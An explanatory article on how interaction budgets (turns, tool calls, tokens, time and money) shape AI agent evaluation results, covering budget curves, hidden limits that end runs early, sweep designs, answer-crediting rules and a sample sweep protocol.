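# Interaction budgets in AI evaluation: how results change with the number of turns, tool calls and questions allowed

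## What an interaction budget is and why evaluators vary it

An interaction budget is the maximum number of turns, tool calls or questions that an AI system may use on one task. Budgets are a standard part of testing AI agents, which are language models that act, receive the result and act again in a loop. The choice of budget affects the score, because a low cap cuts off some attempts that would have succeeded with a few more steps. Some evaluators therefore run a budget sweep, in which they score the same test at several budgets and hold everything else fixed. A plot of the success rate against the budget is called a budget curve.

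### The agent loop in one shopping task

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent working at the support desk of an online shop, while a second language model plays the customer. In one published example, a customer named Mei Kovacs wants to exchange a water bottle and a desk lamp but gives no order number, so the agent has to find the order. It asks for her email address and looks it up in the shop's database, but gets an error because no account matches. It then asks for her name and zip code, searches again and receives a customer ID. It uses the ID to open her profile, which lists three orders. It asks Mei for the order number, which she can't remember, and then opens the first order on the list, which contains both items.

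The agent took seven actions to find the order, four tool calls and three questions to the customer. A tool call is one request by the model to an outside program, such as the shop's database here, or a search engine or terminal in other settings. A turn is one model response and the result it gets back. Each action here is its own turn because the shop's rules let the agent make one tool call or write to the customer, but not both at once.

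In many systems, one turn can contain several tool calls. Anthropic's documentation for its agent-building kit describes a four-turn session with its Claude model. Claude runs a set of failing software tests in the first turn, opens two files in the second, edits one file and reruns the tests in the third, and reports in the fourth that they pass. Those four turns contain five tool calls. A cap of two turns would stop the session before the edit, while a cap of five tool calls would let Claude finish the repair. *OfficeTown* (2026), a test of agents on office work, also counts each model response as one turn, however many tool calls it contains. A budget of "20" is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator states the unit.

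The full record of one attempt is its trajectory. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, give a compact notation for it. At step t the agent has a history hₜ, made up of the task x and every observation and action so far. It draws its next action aₜ from π(· | hₜ), the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible actions given that history. The environment then returns a new observation oₜ₊₁, which depends on the history and the action. A budget of T turns ends the record at

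τ≤T = (x, o₁, a₁, …, o_T, a_T),

and a checker assigns the reward R(τ≤T), which is 1 for success. T sits inside the definition of success. A test with a cap measures success within T turns, whether or not the published score mentions T.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, manages its memory of earlier turns and enforces the limits. A test score measures the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states. The harness also determines what counts as a step. An agent that has a browser instead of database tools needs a series of clicks to find an old purchase. In an example from *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026), it clicks on the account menu and then on "My Orders".

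Yao and colleagues set the cap at thirty actions, counting both tool calls and messages to the customer. Under a cap of six, Mei's agent would have stopped one action short of opening her order. It had also wasted an action by asking for the order number, because the profile it had just read already listed the three candidates.

### Three ways to spend more compute

Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, rather than during training. An evaluator can use more of it by letting the model think longer before each action. Anthropic's kit has an "effort" setting for this, which trades time and money for deeper reasoning within each response. The evaluator can also raise the cap so that the agent can take more actions in the same attempt, or run the task several times from the beginning and see whether any attempt succeeds.

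McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, use the term serial scaling for spending extra compute on one longer attempt and parallel scaling for spreading it over several separate ones. Zhu and colleagues use the terms depth and breadth, and combine the two in Pass@(K,T), the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds when each may use at most T turns. Pass@(K,T) does not include the length of the model's thinking, which affects the quality of each action, so the evaluator has to fix it separately.

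By acting, an agent can get information that it couldn't get by thinking longer. Mei's agent could have reasoned for an hour before its first question without working out her zip code, which was in the instructions of the model playing her. It had to ask for the zip code, and it had to call a tool to get the order from a database. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) proposed interaction as a separate scaling axis, arguing that an extra step supplies new information, whereas longer thinking reorganizes what the agent already has.

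Each separate attempt does gather information, but the next attempt starts without it. A second agent sent to help Mei would have to ask for her name again. Running more attempts therefore can't make up for allowing too few actions in each one. To complete Mei's exchange within the shop's rules, an agent needs at least seven actions: ask who she is and what she wants, find the account, open the profile, open the order, look up the available lamps, get her confirmation and place the exchange. If attempts are capped at six actions, every one will fail, no matter how many are run.

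Separate attempts also have a practical drawback. Somebody has to recognize the successful one, which is hard unless a program can check the answer. Yao and colleagues also note that a real support agent has only one chance to serve its customer, so a success on the fourth try may be useless.

Allowing more actions does not always help. An action may return no new information, as when an agent repeats a search that has already failed. If the prompt contains everything needed to answer, there may be little to look up. Actions also have consequences that thinking lacks. The shop allows one exchange per delivered order, so if an agent places the wrong exchange, extra turns won't let it place the right one.

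The three ways of using a budget overlap in practice. With each added turn, the model does some more thinking and has a longer history to read before it responds. A token budget caps how much text a system may read and write on one task, counted in word fragments called tokens, so it also indirectly limits the number of turns.

### Why tests have caps, and what a single cap assumes

The most ordinary reason for a cap is that agents get stuck. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes evaluation software named Inspect. *Setting Limits*, a part of the Inspect manual, warns that models may keep working on a task they have no realistic prospect of completing, and that commands may hang indefinitely. Anthropic's documentation raises the milder concern that an agent with no limit runs until the model stops by itself, which can take a long time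 on an open-ended request such as improving a codebase.

Another reason to cap interaction is money. The model has to process the growing history again at every turn, so late turns tend to involve more text than early ones, although providers charge less for text they have already stored. Giving every system the same cap also makes their scores easier to compare. If one system gets fifteen steps and another gets fifty, a difference in their scores could come from the systems or from the limits. This is probably why default caps tend to stay in use long after somebody first picked them.

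When an attempt reaches a limit, Inspect ends it and scores whatever the agent has produced so far, rather than treating the limit as an error. It nearly always marks the result incorrect, so an agent that was one step from the answer usually gets the same zero as one that was making no progress.

Treating a score from a single budget cap as a measure of ability assumes that a larger budget would barely change the score, though evaluators seldom say so. If the score has levelled off by the cap, the exact cap doesn't matter much and evaluators don't need to vary it. But a score that is still rising at the cap partly reflects the cap itself. McFadyen and colleagues compare the usual setup, a modest token budget and one chance to submit, to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

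Someone who only wants a ranking needs a weaker assumption, that extra budget won't change the order of the systems, though it may change their scores. Either assumption could hold for a particular test, but a score at one cap isn't enough to check. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark that sets agents to work in a computer terminal. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on Terminal-Bench, calls a fixed resource budget "an arbitrary operating point".

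Sometimes the cap reflects how the model will be used. If a company's support agent hands the customer to a human after twenty actions, the success rate at twenty actions is the right measurement for that company. It becomes misleading when other people quote it as a general measure of the model's ability.

### What a sweep can answer

Evaluators most often vary the budget to find out whether a failure came from lack of ability or lack of turns. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) checks this on WebShop, a simulated shopping site with a default cap of fifteen steps, by rerunning the same tasks with thirty. *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test in which agents write tasks for other models, raises the same question about time, since low scores might mean either that the agents could do no better or only that 45 minutes was too short.

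Mei's exchange shows both kinds of failure. The agent would have run out of actions under a cap of six. The actual cap was thirty, and it still failed because it looked through the shop's lamps and chose the wrong one. It already had the catalogue and her preferences by then, so a higher cap would not obviously have helped.

If a model fails a task at fifteen turns but reliably succeeds at thirty, the problem was too few turns. If it still fails at thirty, it may lack the ability, but sixty turns might have been enough, or some other limit may have ended the attempt first. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a turn cap or a timeout can produce an apparent plateau, where more budget brings no measurable gain. For the same reason, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a plain-language account of its work on test budgets, treats a score that is still rising with budget as a lower bound.

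Results at the low end of the curve also need careful interpretation. No agent can complete Mei's exchange in fewer than seven actions, so any agent with a smaller budget will score zero because the task requires more actions. Zhu and colleagues account for this by working out the best possible performance on each task under a tight budget and comparing the agents' results with it.

A sweep also shows how much an extra turn improves the score. If an agent completes 40% of its tasks with ten turns and 46% with twelve, each extra turn in that range adds about three percentage points, and whoever pays for the turns can decide whether the gain is worth the money. This calculation requires scores from at least two budgets.

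Varying the budget also shows whether an agent depends on a generous allowance. Two agents with equal scores at thirty turns may score very differently at ten, and a buyer with a strict limit on cost or delay needs to know which one does better with fewer turns. Safety evaluators care about both high and low budgets for a different reason. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets bear on what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at low budgets bear on how easily people with few resources could misuse a model.

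### Three senses of robustness

Describing such differences by calling one agent more robust than another is ambiguous, because "robust" covers at least three properties and an agent can have one without the others.

Budget robustness is how well a system maintains its success rate when its interaction budget is smaller. An agent that opens Mei's orders directly from her profile has an advantage over one that asks her for a number she doesn't have.

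Recovery concerns what an agent does after it makes a mistake. Mei's agent would have recovered if it had noticed, before placing the exchange, that the lamp did not fit her description, and had gone back to the catalogue. Zhu and colleagues test recovery by inserting a wrong action into an attempt and measuring how the agent carries on. Recovery uses turns, so an agent that makes many mistakes but corrects them well could do fine with thirty actions and badly with ten. Such an agent would have good recovery but poor budget robustness.

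Consistency means getting the same result on repeated runs. Yao and colleagues measure it with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. The choice of measure matters a good deal, because the same agent has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

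Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from success. For a task with success rate p, they compute consistency as (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They use "robustness" only for stability under changed conditions, such as faulty tools, reordered data fields or reworded instructions, and measure it as accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. They don't include a tighter budget among these changes, but the same ratio would work for it.

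An agent's consistency across runs can depend on the cap. If Mei's agent asks its needless question on only some runs, a generous budget leaves enough room to finish either way. When the budget is close to the minimum the task needs, the runs with the extra question fail and the rest may succeed.

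## Choosing what to count and what to hold fixed

An evaluator planning a sweep must first choose a unit for the budget, usually turns, tool calls, questions, tokens, money or elapsed time. The choice matters because models with the same score can differ a lot in how much of these resources they use to reach it.

Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) lists average tokens, cost and time per task for models working in the same harness. Four of its results from June 2026 are:

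| Model | Score | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 73.2% | 242,000 | $0.76 | 7 min 43 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 416,000 | $0.88 | 7 min 52 s |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.4% | 2,470,000 | $1.19 | 6 min 48 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.4% | 247,000 | $0.52 | 9 min 3 s |

The two Gemini models got the same score, but 3.5 Flash used ten times as many tokens as 3.1 Pro and cost more than twice as much. But it finished in three quarters of the time. A tight token cap would hurt Flash more, and a tight time limit would probably hurt Pro more.

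### What each unit measures

A turn cap limits how many times the agent can see a result and respond to it, so turns are a good unit for testing whether feedback helps. They are a poor measure of the amount of work, because an agent can get around the cap by packing many tool calls into one turn. An agent comparing twelve lamps, for example, can request all twelve product pages in one turn instead of twelve, but then it can't use the first page to decide which one to open next.

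Counting tool calls closes this loophole, but a single call can also do a lot of work. An agent in a terminal can write a script that does a hundred searches and run it with one command. A tool-call cap works best when each tool does one narrow job, like the order lookup in the τ-bench shop.

Tool-call caps also disadvantage models that search more. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on BrowseComp, a set of web-research questions. When allowed 100 searches per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 14. When the cap was 30 searches, 43% of Flash's attempts reached it, compared with 9% of Pro's. Liu and colleagues suggest that Pro needs fewer searches because it starts with more knowledge.

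The Terminal-Bench team saw a related difference when it released version 3.0 of its benchmark. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal pass rates, 33.8% and 34.4%. Fable used more tokens but took fewer actions, so a cap on actions would favor Fable and a cap on tokens would favor Sol.

The number of questions measures the burden on whoever answers them. Here too, an agent can combine several questions into one, such as by asking for a name, a zip code and an order number in the same message. An evaluator who wants to prevent this has to count the separate facts requested, which takes some judgment.

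Tokens measure compute better than turns do, because turns vary so much in size. They also cover thinking as well as acting. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Noam Brown argued that single scores obscure trends in capability and safety, and proposed curves of performance against compute instead. Tokens are still an imperfect measure of compute for such curves, since a large model does more computing per token than a small one. A system can also get around a token cap by passing work to a tool that runs another model, if the evaluator doesn't count that model's tokens.

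A budget measured in money can cover everything that has a price. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, recommends including all costs, such as the cost of running an experiment the agent designed. It also points out that comparing agents with people requires a common unit, such as dollars. However, prices change, and if a provider halves its prices, the model's curve shifts even though the model is the same.

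Elapsed time matters to a user who is waiting, but it depends on the provider's hardware and on how busy its servers are. Running several copies of an agent at once also gets more work done in the same hour. Changing the time limit can raise a score too. Terminal-Bench's maintainers (2025) removed an apparently top-ranked result from their leaderboard because the developer, OpenBlock Labs, had altered the timeouts, though they believed the developer had acted in good faith.

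### Converting turns and hours into tokens

Published tests state their limits in different units, so comparing them requires a conversion. McFadyen and colleagues converted the limits of two tests to tokens. Evaluators usually run SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, with 50 to 250 turns, and McFadyen and colleagues estimated that 250 turns is equivalent to about 16 million tokens. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has time limits ranging from ten minutes to 3.3 hours, and they estimated that 3.3 hours is equivalent to about 7.3 million tokens.

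They took these figures from their own runs, which had larger budgets. For each run, they counted the tokens the model had used by the point where the published limit would have applied. They averaged the counts over tasks and runs for each model, then took the median across models.

The exchange rate isn't constant. The same method gives about 473,000 tokens for 50 turns, which is roughly 9,500 per turn, but 64,000 per turn for 250 turns. Five times as many turns used about 34 times as many tokens. Much of this increase probably comes from rereading, because the count includes the growing history each time the model processes it. If each turn adds *a* tokens to the history, the model reads about *at* tokens at turn *t*, and over *T* turns it reads about

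a(1 + 2 + … + T) = aT(T + 1)/2.

Going from 50 turns to 250 multiplies this total by about 25. The rest of the increase could be due to longer turns late in a run, or to the median coming from a different model at each cap.

Raising the time limit from ten minutes to 3.3 hours multiplies the time allowed by 20 but the tokens used by only about eight. A program that runs for an hour uses up time without adding tokens, and any runs that finished before the limit would also lower the average number of tokens per run.

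The figures also vary by model. A model that writes long reasoning or opens several files per turn builds up its history faster, and a model on faster servers processes more tokens in an hour. A cap of 16 million tokens would therefore give some models more than 250 turns and others fewer. The harness also affects the figures. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, which most published tests don't, and they use the converted figures only as rough reference points. An evaluator who needs a conversion should compute it from logs of the test itself and report each model's figure, since the median hides the differences between models.

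### Putting tokens and tool calls on one scale

Researchers at Google and two universities, led by Liu, took a different approach in their work on budget-aware search agents, known as BATS. They cap tool calls, but afterwards they compute what each attempt cost in money. For a question x, the cost is

C(x) = c_token(x) + Σᵢ cᵢ(x) · Pᵢ,

where c_token is the price of all the tokens, cᵢ is the number of calls the agent made to tool i, and Pᵢ is the price of one call. The token part follows the provider's price list, which has separate rates for text the model reads, text it writes, and text the provider has already stored from the previous turn. Each search or page visit costs a flat $0.001, an average that Liu and colleagues calculated from their own experiments.

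In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average of 14.2 searches and 1.4 page visits per question, at a total cost of 9.9 cents. At a tenth of a cent each, the tool calls account for about 1.6 cents of that, and tokens for the other 8.3. If each call cost one cent instead, the total would be about 24 cents and tool calls would make up most of it. A ranking by unified cost can therefore depend on the price of a search. Tool calls also add to the token cost, because the agent has to read every page it opens.

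The formula measures what the agent used, not the budget it was allowed. Liu and colleagues set the budget in tool calls partly because these determine how much outside information the agent can reach, and partly because it is hard to predict how many tokens a long task will need. Their budget of 100 applies to each tool separately, so an agent may make up to 100 searches and 100 page visits, and the run ends when either allowance runs out. In a separate test on customer support, they gave the agent a single allowance for all its tools. A budget of "100 tool calls" could therefore mean 100 calls for each tool or 100 in total.

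In *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling*, Daruki, Hsu and colleagues (2026) also combine tokens and tool calls in one cost measure. Their system, CATS, divides a limited budget between continuing one line of search and starting others. They argue that parallel attempts raise the cost by repeating tool calls, and that having two kinds of cost makes it harder to track costs and compare systems fairly.

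### Limits that stop a run before the stated one

Most tests have several limits, and the first one the agent reaches ends the run. The original SWE-Bench Pro test, for example, allowed 50 turns and $2 per task. If the evaluator raises one limit while another is ending the runs, the score curve shows a false plateau.

The context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once, often fills before a run reaches its turn cap. If the window holds 200,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,500, it is full after 80 turns. If the harness ends the run there, caps of 100, 200 and 400 turns will all give the same score.

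A timeout on the whole task has the same effect. The median time limit in Terminal-Bench 2.0 is 15 minutes. At 30 seconds per turn, that allows 30 turns, so raising the turn cap from 30 to 60 changes nothing. Anthropic warned in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, as quoted on Hacker News, that these timeouts could hide gains in capability, especially for models that think at length. With four-hour limits, the model scored 92.1%. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a summary of the benchmark, lists its score under standard conditions as 82%. The longer runs also used corrected versions of some tasks, so the ten-point difference doesn't measure the effect of time alone.

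Timeouts on single commands are easier to miss. McFadyen and colleagues stopped any tool call that ran longer than 180 seconds and returned an error to the model. If a project's tests take four minutes, an agent that runs them in the ordinary way will get that error every time, so more turns help only if it finds another way to run them.

Evaluators also cap how much a model can write in one response, often including its thinking. A model that reaches this cap while still thinking may never make its tool call, and if this happens on every retry, extra turns don't help. The Terminal-Bench team relaxed its time limits in version 4.0, giving agents eight hours for every task. Leading models now rarely run out of time, but many of the remaining errors come from responses that exceed the output cap.

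Some harnesses shorten tool outputs. Liu and colleagues cut each web page off at 150,000 characters, so an agent will not see the end of a longer page even if it opens the page again.

The harness may also have its own stopping rule. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a second model judged that the agent had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro, when agents received no feedback, this rule ended 92% of runs and the token budget ended the other 8%. Stopping a repetitive agent is sensible, but a flat curve at high budgets is then weak evidence of what those agents would have done with more tokens.

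### What happened when a harness deleted old turns

Many harnesses let a run continue past the context window limit through context compaction, which replaces earlier turns with a summary. Others delete old turns. Either way, the agent may have to use part of its budget to find information again.

Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, measured this in a simulated planning problem. The agent had to complete ten tasks within 24 turns. Some tasks had to wait for others or for a shared resource, and the agent discovered many of these constraints only when an attempt failed. Three of its tools looked up information and the fourth carried out a task. Before each response, the harness deleted the oldest turns until the history fitted a reduced allowance. The model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, worked through the same ten generated problems at each level of compression, with these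 average results:

| Compression | Tasks completed | Turns | Tool calls | Lookups among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 22.9 | 39.5 | 22.2 |
| 2.5 times | 81% | 22.8 | 49.7 | 33.3 |
| 5 times | 72% | 23.1 | 71.4 | 55.1 |
| 10 times | 66% | 23.6 | 77.1 | 63.2 |

Compression hardly changed the number of turns because the turn cap ended most runs, including seven of the ten with full history and eight or nine of the ten with compressed history. Tool calls almost doubled, from about 1.7 per turn to 3.3, and nearly all the extra calls were lookups. Someone who counted only turns would have concluded that compression added almost no work.

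Results also depended on what the harness kept. At fivefold compression, a version that replaced the deleted turns with a list of the facts they contained completed 83% of tasks with 39 tool calls. That is close to the result with full history, although the two results came from separate batches of runs.

This is a small, single-author study with an artificial task and only ten problems per condition. The fall from 83% to 66% was statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the fall to 72% was not. Liu tested two other models at fivefold compression and found no significant change in completion for either, though GPT-5.5 made three times as many lookups. In a simulated household where the agent could look around again, deleting old turns led to no extra lookups. Liu did not vary the 24-turn cap, so it's unclear how much longer runs would have reduced the drop in completion.

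### What to fix and record before a sweep

Published reports often leave out these details. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on the benchmarks they studied, and found that 69% gave no token budget, 77% no time limit and 93% no turn cap. Some of those tests may have had no such limit, but a reader can't tell. Before a sweep, an evaluator should settle and write down:

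- The unit, and what counts toward it. This includes whether a turn can contain several tool calls, whether failed calls count, and whether the token total includes reread text and the work of any helper models.
- Whether the budget applies to each tool, each task or the whole test. METR notes that a fixed budget per task is a different test from an average budget that the system can shift toward harder tasks.
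- What the agent knows about its budget. METR recommends telling it, but considers the size of the effect unclear. In Liu and colleagues' customer support test, with a cap of ten tool calls, a running display of the remaining budget and advice on using it raised success from 47.8% to 55.5%.
- The exact model version, its thinking setting and the output cap per response.
- The harness version, the instructions, the tools, and any shortening of what the tools return.
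- The size of the context window, the point at which compaction starts, and what it keeps.
- How many answers the agent may submit, and what feedback it gets after each one.
- Every other limit, including timeouts and spending caps. These should be loose enough not to interfere at the largest budget in the sweep. The Terminal-Bench team found suitable settings by first running its tasks with far more resources than they needed.
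- For each run, the turns, tool calls, tokens of each kind, time and cost, with the prices used and their date. The log should also state which limit ended the run, or that the agent stopped by itself.

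## Running a budget sweep

An evaluator can produce a budget curve in four ways: score one long run at several cut-offs, start fresh runs under each cap without telling the model, start fresh runs and tell the model how many turns it has, or make the model keep working until its budget runs out. These designs can give different curves for the same model on the same tasks because they measure different things.

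### Scoring one long run afterwards

The design that uses the least compute runs each task only under the largest budget. The harness saves the agent's answer or working files at each smaller cut-off, and the evaluator grades every saved version. The average grade at each cut-off is a point on the curve. The curve shows how far an agent working at its own pace has got by a given turn.

Scoring a run at several points requires no extra work from the model, so the added expense is grading. METR warns that scoring a run partway through can be difficult unless checking a result is very cheap. If an expert has to read each report, grading five versions may cost more than the run.

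*OfficeTown*, published in October 2026, avoids this expense by using only final grades. It ran 406 office tasks with a cap of 48 turns, recorded the turn at which each run ended, and then calculated scores for budgets of 8, 16, 24, 32 and 48 turns. At each budget, a run gets its final score if it ended within that many turns and zero otherwise.

Suppose there are three tasks, and the runs end at turns 10, 20 and 40 with scores of 90, 60 and 30. The average is 0 at a budget of 8 turns, 30 at 16, 50 at 24 and 32, and 60 at 48. This kind of curve can't fall, because the number of tasks is fixed and each run adds a non-negative score that still counts at every larger budget. Its rise is therefore no evidence that extra turns are harmless. If the third agent had a good report at turn 25 and spoiled it by turn 40, the curve would include only the final score of 30.

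This method also scores agents harshly at low budgets. An agent that finishes a draft at turn 12 and checks it until turn 20 scores zero at a budget of 16, although a harness that stopped it at turn 16 could have graded the draft. The curve therefore partly measures how soon agents stop. GPT-6 Astra reached an average score of 40 out of 100 within 16 turns, Claude Opus 5.5 within 18 and Kimi-K2.5 within 42. *OfficeTown* also trained a small model further and tested it on GDPval, another set of professional tasks. The model's final score rose, but it needed more turns to reach a score of 50. These curves alone don't show whether it took longer to produce good work or just longer to stop.

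### Fresh runs with an undisclosed cap

In this design, the evaluator restarts every task from the beginning under each cap and leaves the cap out of the prompt. When the agent reaches the cap, the harness stops it and grades whatever it has produced. This measures how well an agent performs when a system cuts it off without warning, as a server timeout might.

These runs often add little to a single long run. METR notes that curves within one run and across separate runs are comparable only if each run depends on the past and not on expectations about the future. A model that doesn't know its cap draws its action from π(· | hₜ), where hₜ doesn't contain T, so the first ten turns of its 60-turn runs will look like its ten-turn runs, apart from chance. If the harness can save and grade the agent's work at turn 10, the evaluator gets the same point on the curve without new runs.

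This stops being true once the model has some idea of its budget. METR compares such a model to a person who would choose a different strategy for a day's work than for a week's. An agent told in the prompt that it has 60 turns may spend the first ten reading files, whereas an agent that expected only ten turns might have started writing by the third. Leaving the number out of the prompt may not be enough, since a model could also learn the limit from a warning that the harness displays or from training on the same benchmark.

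Fresh runs use fewer turns and tokens than the number of caps suggests. With *OfficeTown*'s five budgets, they would take at most 8 + 16 + 24 + 32 + 48 = 128 turns per task, compared with 48 for the longest run alone. The relative increase in tokens is smaller because later turns use more tokens. If a run's total tokens grow as T(T + 1)/2, as estimated earlier, the five runs together use about 1.9 times as many tokens as the longest one.

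### Fresh runs with a disclosed cap

To measure how well a model plans within a limit, an evaluator has to tell it the limit. Zhu and colleagues do this in the system prompt, which gives the maximum number of turns, the number completed and the number remaining. The harness updates these counts before each action. The prompt also defines a turn as one action followed by one observation, and instructs the model to take only one action per turn and not to expect more turns after the last one. Their largest limits ranged from 10 turns for writing programs to 70 for FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes.

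Running fresh with a disclosed cap suits deployments where the operator knows the limit and can pass it on. It costs about as much as running fresh with an undisclosed cap. METR would ideally tell agents the scoring rule as well as the budget. This could matter at tight caps, because an agent that knows it can get partial credit has a reason to save a rough draft early.

The resulting score reflects both skill at the task and skill at pacing, and there is little evidence on how much disclosing the budget changes it. The customer-support test described earlier can't isolate the effect because its agents got both a running count and advice on using their budget. A cleaner test would run the same tasks at the same cap, with the running count as the only difference.

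### Runs that continue until the budget runs out

A higher cap has no effect on an agent that stops before reaching the lower one. If the agent submits its answer at turn 20, raising the cap from 60 to 120 turns won't change the score. To find out whether more work would have helped, the evaluator has to keep the agent from finishing early.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, made agents use their whole budget on tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Whenever an agent tried to finish, the harness replaced that action with an instruction to keep working. They measured the budget by the length of the agent's accumulated context, which in one search test ranged from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. For each budget, they started a new run from the original question. This design uses the most compute because every run uses its full allowance.

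Unlike *OfficeTown*'s, the curve can fall. Li and colleagues found that individual tasks switched back and forth between solved and unsolved as the budget grew. They suggest that a long history sometimes led agents to lose answers they had found earlier, and that a fresh run may also take a different path by chance. These explanations are hard to separate with one run per budget, but saving the answer at several points within each forced run would help. If a saved answer is right and a later one from the same run is wrong, the agent changed it while continuing to work.

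The instruction to continue can hurt performance, because a model may take it as a hint that its answer was wrong. McFadyen and colleagues tried to keep their version neutral. After each submission, they invited the model to "refine your previous answer or try a substantially different approach". In the condition without feedback, the model got the same acknowledgement for right and wrong answers.

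### Crediting the best, first or last answer

When an agent can submit more than once, the evaluator has to decide which answer counts. Suppose an agent submits a wrong answer at turn 6, the right one at turn 11 and another wrong one at turn 19. The three possible rules give these scores:

| Answer credited | Cap of 8 | Cap of 16 | Cap of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best so far | 0 | 1 | 1 |
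| Last so far | 0 | 1 | 0 |

McFadyen and colleagues score each run by its best answer, so their curves can't fall either. They also rescored the no-feedback runs by first answer and by last answer, and solve rates fell on most of their benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models would reach a correct answer and then abandon it. On SWE-Bench Pro the scoring choice made no difference, because models that found a correct repair kept it. In a small pilot, having a language model choose among the submitted answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

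Which answer to score depends on who will use it. Scoring the first answer suits a chatbot whose users act on its first reply, and scoring the last suits a client who receives a finished report. Scoring the best answer makes sense when the user can recognize success. An attacker trying to break into a computer can, so this is a reasonable way to estimate what a model makes possible, but it would be too generous for a patient asking about symptoms, who may not recognize the right answer.

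Crediting the best answer also gives an unreliable grader more chances to make a mistake in the model's favor. If the grader accepts a wrong answer with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of N wrong answers is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. McFadyen and colleagues checked their grading model on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found that it had accepted one of 2,186 incorrect answers. At that rate, the chance of accepting at least one of ten wrong answers is about 0.5%. If the grader accepted 2% of wrong answers, the chance would be 18%.

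### Feedback and stopping rules

Oracle feedback means telling the model during the test whether its submitted answer is correct. McFadyen and colleagues ran every task in their main experiment with and without it. With feedback, a run ended at the first fully correct answer, so on tasks marked simply right or wrong, the best answer was also the last. Without feedback, the model had to judge whether it had finished.

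They consider oracle feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. Even for code, the benchmark's check may be better than the one available in real use. A developer's agent can run the project's existing tests, but a benchmark usually grades with hidden tests, and telling the agent whether it passed those gives it information the developer wouldn't have.

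Feedback also makes guessing worthwhile, because an agent told whether each answer is right needs at most four submissions to solve a question with four options. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason. On HealthBench the model received more detailed feedback, its points out of the total, which is more useful for revising an answer than "incorrect".

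Runs without feedback need another way to end. McFadyen and colleagues used the rule described earlier, in which a second model checks for repeated answers. They usually counted submissions only if the agent had used no other tool between them, but on their mathematics tasks, computation between submissions did not reset the count. On Terminal-Bench, this rule ended about 66% of the runs without feedback, and the token budget ended the rest. With feedback, about 66% of runs ended with a correct answer.

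Such a rule can be too strict or too lenient, and McFadyen and colleagues caution that the second model may judge equivalence less reliably on some benchmarks than on others. The evaluator can test a stopping rule by letting a sample of runs continue past the third repeated answer, then checking the complete records to see how often a later answer was better. In a test that forces agents to spend the whole budget, the rule has to be off because it would end runs early.

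### The best possible score at each cap

Because a tight cap can make some tasks impossible, the evaluator should work out the highest score that any agent could get before blaming the model. If mᵢ is the fewest turns in which task i can be completed, the upper bound at a cap of T turns is

U(T) = (number of tasks with mᵢ ≤ T) / (total number of tasks).

If 30 of 100 tasks need at least ten turns, the highest possible score with a cap of eight turns is 70%. A model that scores 56% under that cap has solved 80% of the tasks that could be solved.

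Zhu and colleagues found that a model with extra training had no clear advantage at tight caps, even where results were well below this bound. Impossible tasks therefore couldn't fully explain the lack of a clear advantage.

For a game on a known grid, a program can find the shortest route. For office work or programming, the evaluator may have to use the shortest successful run by any person or model. This can overestimate mᵢ, because a quicker solution may exist. The calculated bound is then too low, and some real failures look unavoidable. Assuming knowledge the agent doesn't have leads to an underestimate instead. Someone who already knew Mei Kovacs's order number could skip several of the seven actions her exchange requires, but the agent has to find it. The minimum should include the turns needed to gather information, and should use the same definition of a turn as the test.

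### A sample protocol

This example uses a benchmark with 100 tasks, a usual cap of 30 turns and a program that can grade unfinished work. The following sweep measures how the agent progresses at its own pace and how it performs when it is told its limit.

1. Run ten of the tasks with a cap of 120 turns and no mention of it in the prompt. If nearly all runs end by turn 60, use 60 as the largest cap. Check that timeouts and output limits aren't ending runs first.
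2. Estimate the minimum number of turns for each task and calculate U(T).
3. Use caps of 8, 15, 30 and 60. Doubling covers a wide range cheaply, since one run at each of the three smaller caps takes at most 53 turns in total, less than one run at the largest.
4. Run every task five times with an undisclosed cap of 60. Save the agent's work at turns 8, 15 and 30, and grade those versions along with the final one. This takes 500 runs and at most 30,000 turns.
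5. Run every task five times under each of the four caps, with the cap disclosed. This takes another 2,000 runs and at most 56,500 turns. An evaluator who can't afford that could keep only the cap closest to the intended use.
6. Give no feedback on correctness and grade the state of the work when the run ends. If real users will have an automatic checker, add runs with feedback and report them separately.
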